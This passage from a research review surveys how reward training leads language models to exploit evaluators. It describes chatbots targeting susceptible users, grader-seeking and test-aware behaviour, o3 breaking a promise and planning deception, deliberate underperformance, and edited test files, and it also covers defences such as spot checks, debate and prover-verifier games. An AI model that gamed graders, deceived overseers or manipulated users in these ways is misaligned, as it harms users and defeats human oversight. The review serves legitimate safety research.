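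Standard tests also failed to reveal the targeting. Williams and colleagues used two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and a test of toxic language. Higher scores are worse:

| Chatbot from the therapy setting | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| All users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2% of users susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
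| Trained with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original on the tests. The test questions didn't include a user profile, so nothing in them triggered the harmful behaviour. The version trained with safety data looked safest because that data had taught it to do well on ordinary prompts like those in the tests, but it still gave harmful advice in the therapy setting.

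One remedy would be to repeat the tests with susceptible users' profiles attached. In the discussion below the blog version, one of the researchers expected this to produce much worse scores and said they would try it. Developers would still have to know which traits to include, and few would think to test for a trait like a fondness for red.

### What the simulation leaves open

The result can be questioned because the researchers designed the simulated susceptible users to always reward encouragement, whereas real people are inconsistent and usually don't rate a reply at all. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. They argue that their result would hold even if only a small minority of real users gave such feedback, and that some people probably do, because they want validation, judge by how they feel at the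 time or can't see what the chatbot did.

This reply is only partly convincing. One person in fifty plausibly does sometimes give a thumbs-up to bad advice. But the result also requires those people to do so often enough and to differ from everyone else in a way the chatbot can detect, both of which the simulation guaranteed.

The tests with colours and ordinary messages show that the chatbot doesn't need a label that mentions gullibility. This addresses part of the complaint about planted cues, though half the users in those tests were susceptible. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) said in an earlier version that models "surgically target" vulnerable users. The published abstract drops "surgically", which is fair given how often the chatbot misjudged people when the cues were subtle.

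The models were also small. Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so it isn't specific to Llama. But those runs covered the four basic settings and don't show whether larger models are better at singling out susceptible users. The researchers expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, but their own attempts at training over conversations of up to ten turns were too unstable to test this.

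### Whether models treat real people differently

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) used short user biographies, as Perez and colleagues had in 2022, to test whether GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B answered the same factual questions equally well for different users. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin, and some came from real people. The models gave vulnerable users worse answers. This isn't evidence that the models were exploiting anyone's ratings, since a model could give less educated users worse answers just because it had picked up stereotypes from its training text.

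A user's claimed expertise seems to have little effect on sycophancy. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's incorrect belief 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner, intermediate or advanced changed the rate by no more than 4.4% for any model.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) came closer to normal use by giving two models real users' past conversations. The models reflected a user's political perspective more when they could infer the user's views from those conversations. Demographic traits had no significant effect. The models were therefore adapting to users' beliefs rather than to how easily users could be misled.

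A more relevant cue may be whether someone seems willing to hear disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote some simulated users' messages to sound closed to it and others to sound open. The 14 models inappropriately agreed with the least open users 34.2% of the time and with the most open ones 14.0% of the time. In the human preference labels they examined, people also preferred agreeable answers more strongly when the user seemed less open. Training on such labels could teach a model to agree more with the people who least want correction, though the pattern varied between datasets.

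Models can also exploit a vulnerability without being trained on ratings. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden sales goal that conflicted with what each model would otherwise recommend. Each simulated customer mentioned either a vulnerability or its opposite, such as being very short of money or having plenty. Twelve models used customers' distress or money troubles to push the goal.

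Across the nine open models, the rate of exploitation was 6.7 percentage points higher than in the matched control when customers mentioned distress, and 10.4 points higher when they mentioned money trouble. The models exploited customers who said they didn't understand the subject slightly less than those who said they did. GPT-6.1 Sol followed the sales goal in at most 2.1% of replies, so the behaviour isn't inevitable in capable models. The models in this experiment were told to sell and didn't learn the tactic from feedback. But the experiment shows that many models can already use a personal disclosure to pressure a customer, so they wouldn't have to learn how from training on ratings.

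Real people may well reward such pressure. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advised human participants while pursuing a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers helpful.

Companies do train on such reactions, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to a reply with "Love". Its input included up to ten turns of conversation, which may reveal much about the person reacting. The researchers combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) notes that this work reported both a gain with live users and pressure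 towards reward hacking.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that its developers chose not to use users' thumbs-up ratings directly in reinforcement learning. Users often gave these ratings while exchanging pleasantries at the end of a conversation, so a model could earn them with flattery. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict approval by recognising the activity instead of judging the reply. This is a real example of a system learning which situations produce approval, although it distinguished between types of conversation and did not identify susceptible users.

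None of these studies trained a model on real people's ratings and then checked whether it had singled out the susceptible people. Williams and colleagues considered such an experiment but thought it would be very costly and, in settings like theirs, possibly unethical.

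## Models that act on beliefs about their grader

The simulated chatbot that singled out susceptible users may have had no beliefs about what its raters reward. Researchers have tested for such beliefs mainly with automated evaluators, such as reward models and graders for programming tasks.

### A model built to please reward models

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), built a model to do whatever it believes reward models rate highly. They started from Claude 3.5 Haiku and invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. For example, reward models were said to score recipes higher for containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense, and to penalise answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They had a language model write paper abstracts, company memos and other documents that treated these errors as established facts,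 then trained Claude on those documents.

They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 errors, first on about 70,000 example answers and then by reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that really had those 47 errors. They removed example answers where any of the other five could have applied, and the simulated reward model neither rewarded nor penalised those five. One of the five was a supposed liking for poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself.

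Training on the documents alone barely changed the model's behaviour. Once the researchers began rewarding it for exploiting the 47 errors, it also exploited the other five more often.

The model may simply have learned to do the things on a particular list, since the documents traced all 52 errors to one fictional Oxford study. A second test makes this less likely. The researchers showed the model several news articles, one of which described a newly discovered error, such as favoring needless code blocks. They then asked a question about a different article and checked whether the answer contained a needless code block.

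The model might simply have become suggestible, so the researchers also used articles that attributed the odd preference to other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. They measured how much more often the model followed the preference when the articles attributed it to reward models. This difference was close to zero before the model was trained with rewards for exploiting errors, and it grew during that training.

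When the researchers repeated the process without the documents about reward models, the model exploited unrewarded errors much less, so the documents had helped to produce the behaviour.

This is good evidence that a model can connect its rewards with facts about its evaluator and then act on new facts of the same kind, but not that ordinary training produces such a model. Marks and colleagues stated the evaluator's errors outright in thousands of documents and rewarded 47 examples of exploiting them. A model in ordinary training gets scattered remarks about raters and much noisier rewards.

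The result also depends on the training method. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviour spread to the held-out errors when they trained the model on pairs of high-reward and low-reward answers, but not when they trained it only to imitate high-reward answers. They also found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited several quite different errors, which suggests a common mechanism. In the original Llama model, though, the same feature responded to chemistry and technology text, so its meaning is unclear.

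Asking such a model about its aims may not reveal them. Marks and colleagues trained theirs to hide its objective, then invited four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the training data and succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model and hadn't found the answer after more than 70 hours of combined work.

### How o3 came to reason about grading

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 learned to think about graders, though OpenAI didn't intend to teach it to. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of how the model's written reasoning changed during one stretch of reinforcement learning, which was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training.

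The researchers gave earlier and later copies of the model a set of alignment tests, invented situations that tempt a model to lie, cheat or underperform. The share of responses in which the model said it seemed to be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on any. The share stayed at zero on hard engineering tasks, so the model wasn't just repeating a learned phrase everywhere.

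A wider kind of reasoning, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming, increased on both sets of tasks. It includes any reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the story in the prompt. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. In a programming task, for example, the model reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer. Later copies also searched more often for a grader among the files they could reach.

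In a test about falsifying logs, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The incentive seems to have mattered more. In one quiz, the researchers told the model that a high score would block its deployment, and in a variant they told it that a low score would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly.

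A model that reasons more about oversight doesn't necessarily act on that reasoning more often. In a survey that tested whether the model would give a safety board false copies of its answers, later versions of the model reasoned more about oversight but took misaligned actions about as often as earlier ones.

Safety training had mixed effects. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses by the time OpenAI released the model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about grading. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On the quiz, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

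Such reasoning seems to be rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.03% of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic and about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic. They manually checked only the cases an automated filter had flagged, so the true rates could be higher.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

What a model writes doesn't reliably show which beliefs about its grader affect its behaviour, because it can leave out a belief it acts on or mention one that has no effect. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore tested the effect of such beliefs directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

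The researchers began with a choice that has no right answer, such as whether to build a Python list with a comprehension (a compact expression) or a longer loop. They then described two imaginary worlds. In one, OpenAI's automated code grader gives higher scores to comprehensions, while OpenAI's leadership wants loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed. A language model expanded each preference into about 4,600 documents, including style guides, blog posts and meeting transcripts. The documents described what the grader and the leadership wanted but never how an AI responded, so the model trained on them had no behaviour to imitate.

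The researchers trained one copy of the model on the first world and another copy on the second, then gave both the same programming tasks. The measurement is

grader gap = share of comprehensions if the grader prefers them − share of comprehensions if the grader prefers loops

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means it sides with the leadership. A gap of zero is harder to interpret because the model might be weighing the two equally, ignoring both or failing to recall the documents.

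An earlier version of the test failed because it gave the model only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions. A model that acts only to please users could likewise conclude that users share the grader's preference. Giving the two parties opposite preferences blocks that inference.

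The team could have stated the preferences in the prompt, but this tends to make capable models suspicious. When the team tried it, one model decided the grader's stated preference was a trap and followed the leadership instead. Another chose the users' preference because it thought graders would reward that.

The main experiment used four copies of o3 saved at different points in the same pre-safety training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. The researchers tested three style choices and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They trained 36 separate models for each copy, or 144 in all.

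The gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other parties grew from the earliest copy to the latest, on average across 14 kinds of programming task. The gaps among the other three changed much less. If later copies had simply become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main kinds of task and uncertain on the other two.

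A preference for comprehensions is harmless, so the team repeated the test with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and in the other set they swap. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, on a programming task that it could finish only by using that tool. It broke the promise at these rates:

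| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds that the late copy broke its promise were about 68 times as high under one belief as under the other, compared with about twice as high for the early copy. A second honesty test, on falsifying logs, showed the same pattern.

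The late copy had broken the promise about as often before reading any of the documents, so they didn't make it dishonest, and the 87% is roughly its normal rate. The belief that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, even though the same documents told it that the leadership wanted the task finished. In one transcript that the researchers picked as an example, the model recalled the leadership's demand for honesty, decided that the grader wouldn't pass an honest failure, and planned what it called "explicit deception".

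False beliefs drove this behaviour, since the two copies differed only in what they believed. The evaluator was an automated code grader.

### How far to trust the measurement

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose leanings they already knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified all three. On the other three kinds of task, it rated the model trained to please users as leaning slightly towards the grader.

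The team attributes the error to that model's training, which was the least successful of the three. This may be right, but a test biased towards the grader would produce the same error, and the original gpt-oss-120b also leaned towards the grader. Comparing gaps between copies of a model is therefore safer than relying on the size of any single gap, since every copy was given the same documents.

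A stronger check used two models from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, which had trained them on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. Their average gap for comprehensions, across the three parties opposed to the grader, rose as follows:

| Model | Before training that rewarded cheating | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
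| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents did not mention test files. A model that had learned only to edit test files would have no reason to change how it builds lists, so the cheating seems to have come with a broader tendency to follow the grader. Redwood had independently judged that the training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b than on Kimi K2.5, which matches the measurements.

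The rising trend comes from only one training run of one family of models, on mostly short programming tasks. The copies of o3 had no safety training, so the 87% doesn't describe the o3 that people used. The researchers also needed many attempts before the documents reliably affected behaviour, so a future model may show no gap in the test because the documents failed.

Training on millions of words about graders could also change a model in unintended ways. The honesty documents, for instance, described situations much like the promise test, and both sets of documents made the early copy break promises much less often than usual. This probably didn't cause the difference between the two beliefs, but it means neither percentage is a good estimate of how the model would normally behave.

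### Signs of grader awareness and test awareness in current models

Højmark and colleagues summarise related evidence from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their output to it. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. Claude Mythos Preview once submitted a deliberately worse answer because a perfect one might look suspicious.

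The Claude Fable 5 results are more informative because Anthropic's researchers intervened on the model. When they suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, so it was using that representation to score well. The experiment doesn't show whether the model was also acting against what Anthropic wanted, which the promise test measured in o3.

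Recognising a test is different from knowing what the test rewards. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined the effect of each separately in six models at OpenAI. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its results. Telling it the correct objective of the test, or an incorrect one, shifted its results substantially in opposite directions.

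They also found that all six models did worse on safety tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. A model that tries to satisfy an evaluator but misjudges what the evaluator wants can look less safe than it is. People usually worry about the reverse, that a model will behave well only while someone is testing it.

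Knowing about the test did seem to matter for one recent model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It needn't conflict with the OpenAI result, because telling a model that its behaviour is being measured also hints at what the test rewards.

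Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported an effect in the same direction in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a talk on earlier models. Removing a model's awareness of being tested increased its covert misbehaviour, and adding awareness reduced it.

Models' awareness of being tested keeps rising. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that this awareness shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit. The figures for three other recent Claude models were 36%, 35% and 32%. An AI judge assigned these scores after another model had examined the audited model's internal activity. cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because awareness in 43% of transcripts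 could inflate the audit's results a great deal or hardly at all.

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published a post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, with findings from its tests of unreleased models. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

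Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

When a model says it is in a test, that isn't always its real reason for acting as it does. During one of the institute's security evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often gave invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Counting remarks about tests, as most of these studies do, can therefore overstate how much a model's belief that it is in a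 test drives its behaviour.

### Reward, hidden aims or a guess at what the experimenter wants

Researchers disagree about why models act on beliefs about their grader. The most direct explanation is that reinforcement learning has given some models a general tendency to pursue reward. On this view, tracking the grader works on almost any task, so training keeps strengthening the tendency. The steady rise in o3's grader gap fits this explanation well.

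Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes the best-known argument against expecting models to act on beliefs about their grader. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, and that a model needn't represent reward or want it. This is a good reason not to assume that a trained model pursues reward, but it still could. If some of the model's successful attempts include reasoning about the grader, reward will strengthen that reasoning too.

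In the formula for the optimised policy, with β at 0.1, a reward advantage of only 0.25 would be enough to raise the probability of a response from 2% to 20.6%, which multiplies its odds by about 12.7. The comparison is rough because o3's remarks about alignment tests came up in situations it hadn't trained on.

Another reading is that a model pleases its graders to protect some hidden aim, such as avoiding changes to itself. The contrastive test can't distinguish this from wanting approval for its own sake, because the model would follow the grader in both cases. There is a little evidence for hidden aims in the released o3, which sometimes underperformed on the quiz when a high score would block its deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the consequences for deployment were at least part of the reason. But their tests for a generally malicious character in the late training copy found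 nothing, and much of that copy's reasoning about grading includes no purpose beyond passing.

A less sinister reading comes from psychology. People in experiments often work out what the study is about and then behave as they think the researcher hopes they will, an effect psychologists call demand characteristics. Before a language model is tested, it has already trained on a lot of text about reward models and alignment tests. If guessing the purpose of a task helps a model score well, training will encourage guessing, even if the model has no aims of its own.

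This reading predicts that the behaviour will fade when nothing in the prompt resembles a test, whereas a model with a hidden aim would keep pursuing it. The tiny rates of metagaming in ordinary ChatGPT traffic support this prediction, although safety training may also have reduced them. The OpenAI result on stated objectives fits too, since the models responded to what they thought the test was for, not merely to being tested. Even so, this reading doesn't make the behaviour safe, because the late copy of o3 broke its promise whether it was pursuing reward or playing the part it thought the task called for.

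Sceptics also object to the word "metagaming". A language model receives only text, and to respond sensibly it has to work out who wrote it and why. If the true answer is "a researcher who is testing me", it seems odd to fault the model for noticing. Schoen and Nitishinskaya accept that such reasoning does no harm in itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their experiment, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that a model can think about its graders and then ignore what they want.

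A more practical objection is that the faults people meet in daily use look automatic. A coding assistant that exaggerates its success will often keep doing so after the user explains that this is unwelcome, whereas a model flexibly pursuing approval would stop. Fable 5.1's cheating also seems automatic, since it cheated almost as much after being told about the benchmark.

But a reflex can't explain why two copies of o3 with the same training history treated a promise so differently after reading about different graders. Both probably occur, reflexes more often in everyday work and belief-driven behaviour more often in tasks that resemble training. Højmark and colleagues say their results apply only to the kinds of task they tested.

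### From automated graders to people

None of these experiments involved a human rater, but the mechanism doesn't obviously depend on the evaluator being non-human. A model needs only some information about its evaluator and a reward for using it. Models have plenty of information about human raters, including published studies showing that people favour long and confident answers.

However, there are reasons to expect a weaker effect with human raters. A programming grader is consistent, so acting on a correct belief about it can turn a sure failure into a sure success. If human raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, acting on a correct belief about that preference raises the chance of winning only from 50% to 60%, so training has much less to reinforce. According to the latent-knowledge argument, a model could end up simulating what its evaluators believe, but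 a person is far harder to simulate than a set of unit tests.

The tendency also seems specific to whatever gives the reward. The model that Marks and colleagues built followed the supposed preferences of reward models more than those of mathematicians or reviewers. In o3, the grader gained influence relative to users, but users gained little or none relative to the leadership or the EU law. So a model that has learned to follow a code grader hasn't necessarily learned to exploit people.

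Chat models are the more worrying case, because human preferences do shape their rewards. Researchers could run the contrastive test on copies of a chat model saved before and after RLHF. One set of documents would describe raters who mark down any admission of doubt and developers who want doubt expressed, and the other would swap these preferences. If the later copy hid its uncertainty much more often with the first set than with the second, and the earlier copy didn't, training on human judgements would have taught the model to act on beliefs about its raters.

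## How evaluators can make themselves harder to exploit

In most of the experiments so far, the model adapted while the evaluator kept judging the same way. But evaluators can change strategy too, and developers can change the rules so that misleading answers receive less reward.

### Random checks by experts

Take the earlier invented example, in which raters approve 70% of correct answers and 80% of persuasive wrong ones. Suppose an expert now checks a random share c of the answers and rejects every wrong one, while correct answers still win approval 70% of the time. A persuasive wrong answer wins approval with probability

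0.8 × (1 − c)

which falls to 70% when c is 12.5%. Checking one answer in eight therefore removes the advantage of persuasion. The table shows what this does to training with β at 0.05, for a model that starts with 50% correct answers and 10% persuasive wrong ones:

| Answers checked | Approval of persuasive wrong answers | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 40% |
| 5% | 76% | 60% |
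| 12.5% | 70% | 83% |
| 25% | 60% | 97% |

When an expert checks 12.5% of answers, persuasive wrong answers earn the same reward as correct ones, so training leaves the ratio between them at one to five. Getting rid of the wrong answers takes more checks. An expert who catches only half of the persuasive errors has to check 25% of answers to have the same effect.

This assumes that the model can't tell which answers the expert will check. If the expert checks only medical questions, and these make up 12.5% of the total, the model's best response is to answer those correctly and be persuasive everywhere else. With β at 0.05, it gets nearly every medical question right but only 40% of the others, so its overall accuracy is 48%, compared with 83% when it can't predict the checks. The model doesn't need to predict them perfectly, because persuasion earns more reward wherever the chance of a check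 is below 12.5%. Since o3 learned to look for its grader, predictable checks are a real weakness.

Expert checks help against biases that most raters share, provided the experts don't share them. Giving raters more time doesn't make up for a lack of expertise. For *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. The freelancers became more confident in the answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

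A single rate of checking may not be enough when raters differ. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, susceptible users rated harmful advice 8.61 out of 10 on average and the untrained chatbot's replies 4.30. If an expert scored harmful advice at 1 and left the other ratings alone, the checks would have to cover about 57% of conversations with those users to remove the incentive to give harmful advice. A model that acts on its beliefs about the grader may also keep misleading people if it wrongly thinks nobody checks, at least until enough rejected answers have changed its behaviour.

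### Retraining the reward model

To fix a reward model that misjudges unfamiliar outputs, such as the repetitive nonsense in the earlier example, developers usually collect labels on the current policy's outputs, retrain the reward model on them, train the policy against the new version, and repeat.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that this cycle can still fail. It treats the cycle as a Stackelberg game in which the policy moves first by producing outputs and the reward model responds by fitting the labels on them. Ordinary training doesn't account for that response. It pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest now, including outputs the reward model overrates, and the next round of retraining then relies on a narrow set of exploitative outputs, which the paper calls alignment collapse.

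In a simulation with a known target, the policy first moved towards the target under repeated training and then drifted away. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true preferences, and a larger one did substantially better. Evaluators who collect fresh labels therefore also need a reward model that can fit them.

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, makes the policy take account of how its outputs will change the reward model. In its simplest form, it replaces the reward r with

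r − γ × (r − U) × s

where U is the value the labeller would give the output, s measures how easily retraining moves the reward model's score for that output, and γ sets the strength of the correction. If the reward model overrates an output, new labels will soon pull its score down, so the correction lowers the reward in advance. Since U is normally unknown, a second version estimates the error from how the score changed between the last two versions of the reward model.

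Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a small Llama model, with another Llama model in place of human labellers. A third model compared the results on 817 questions. The version that could consult the labeller beat ordinary repeated training in 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties, but it chose outputs using information that the ordinary method lacked. The version developers could use in practice won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374, a win rate of 54.6% without the ties. This gives p = 0.029 on a test for improvement only. A test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.06, so the evidence for this version is weak.

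The correction is also odd in that it makes a policy plan for its effect on its own evaluator. The full mathematical version favours outputs that raise the reward model's later scores, whether or not the increase is justified. The versions in the experiment avoid much of this problem because they include only an output's effect on its own score.

Even with this remedy, retraining can't correct errors that raters approve of or distinguish between raters with different tastes. A model that adapts to its grader would also adapt to the retrained one.

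### Searching for the evaluator's errors

The pressure that leads a policy to exploit an evaluator can also help developers find the evaluator's mistakes. In October 2026, Formenti and colleagues trained two policies to look for such mistakes. They first trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts, using labels from a language model instead of people. If the five models disagree about which of two answers is better, at least some have probably learned the preference badly.

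One policy, the Leader, writes an answer, and another, the Follower, reads it and writes an alternative. The score is the variance of the five models' predictions about the pair, which measures how much they disagree. The Leader tries to minimise this score and the Follower tries to maximise it. Developers could then send the resulting pairs to people for labelling. The Leader keeps changing so that the Follower can't rely on the quirks of one fixed opponent. A Follower trained this way also followed instructions better than one trained against a frozen Leader.

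Disagreement among the five models was a moderately good warning sign of error. On new comparisons, their average prediction matched the labeller 92.0% of the time in the tenth with the least disagreement and 59.4% in the tenth with the most. Training the two policies raised the share of pairs above a high-disagreement threshold from 10% to 33.7%. It also raised the share of all pairs that were both above the threshold and wrongly predicted from 4.4% to 9.6%.

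Those last figures count errors per pair generated, but generating a pair costs much less than having a person label it. Among pairs above the threshold, the preference models got about 30% wrong when the pairs came from the trained policies and roughly 44% wrong when they came from the untrained ones. Someone with money for a thousand labels would apparently have found more errors by generating many pairs with the untrained policies and labelling the most disputed ones. The researchers haven't yet shown that labelling these pairs makes the preference models harder to exploit.

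The search misses errors on which all five models agree. About half of the errors in the trained policies' pairs fell below the threshold, and even in the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement, the models were wrong 8% of the time. Biases that raters share would be harder still to find, because the method looks for gaps in what the models learned from their labels and treats the labels as correct. If the models all learn from people who prefer persuasive wrong answers, they will all predict that preference and the variance will be close to zero.

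In a variation of the search, each preference model would learn from a different group of people, and disagreement between the models might show where the groups' judgements conflict. The search does not address a policy's beliefs about its grader.

### Debate between models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, with each rewarded for winning. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. If so, a debater who lies will usually lose to one who points out the lie, and honest argument becomes the equilibrium strategy.

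The figures from the random checks show what this requires. Suppose a critic now attacks every answer. It gets the judge to reject a share e of the persuasive wrong answers that would otherwise have won approval, and a share f of the correct ones. Correct answers do better if

0.7 × (1 − f) > 0.8 × (1 − e)

If the critic persuades the judge to reject 20% of the correct answers, it must expose more than 30% of the persuasive wrong ones. A critic that can discredit correct and wrong answers equally well does not remove the advantage of persuasion.

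Kenton and colleagues added such a critic to their maths experiment, which used an AI judge. The same model learned both roles, and the critic lost whatever reward the solver gained. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, instead of falling. This is more useful than the higher peak, because developers usually lack the correct answers they would need to know when to stop training. The solutions also no longer impersonated the judge.

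But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every question because the judge favoured length, so the researchers capped critiques at 150 words. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations. Debate therefore gives both players a reason to learn the judge's habits, and it helps only to the extent that each player can expose the other.

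*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when a critic helps a judge, without training the models on the results. It tested five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The share of wrong answers these judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit, so a single critique would have worked as well with less computation.

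### Prover-verifier games

A prover-verifier game also aims to make correct answers easy to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which one language model plays two provers. The helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince a much smaller verifier model, and the sneaky prover is rewarded for wrong solutions that convince it. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from all rounds so far, including those that fooled earlier verifiers.

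Training aims for a helpful prover whose solutions are all correct, and a verifier that accepts those solutions and rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could produce. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the game, these conditions hold exactly when there is an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and the provers respond. The proof assumes provers that could give any answer, so it doesn't guarantee that training will meet these conditions.

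The researchers tested the prover-verifier game on primary-school maths problems and gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When they trained a model only to be correct, its solutions became harder for people to judge, and eventually almost unreadable. With the prover-verifier game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on. But the prover was less accurate than a model trained only to be correct, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. It leaves tests with people to future work.

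Unlike a reward model, the verifier learned from an answer key rather than human labels, so it didn't inherit their biases. This only works for tasks that have an answer key. The game also trains the sneaky prover to exploit the verifier's weaknesses, then trains the next verifier against that prover. The game stopped working when the verifier was as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. The game also doesn't address differences between human raters.

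### Debates in front of people

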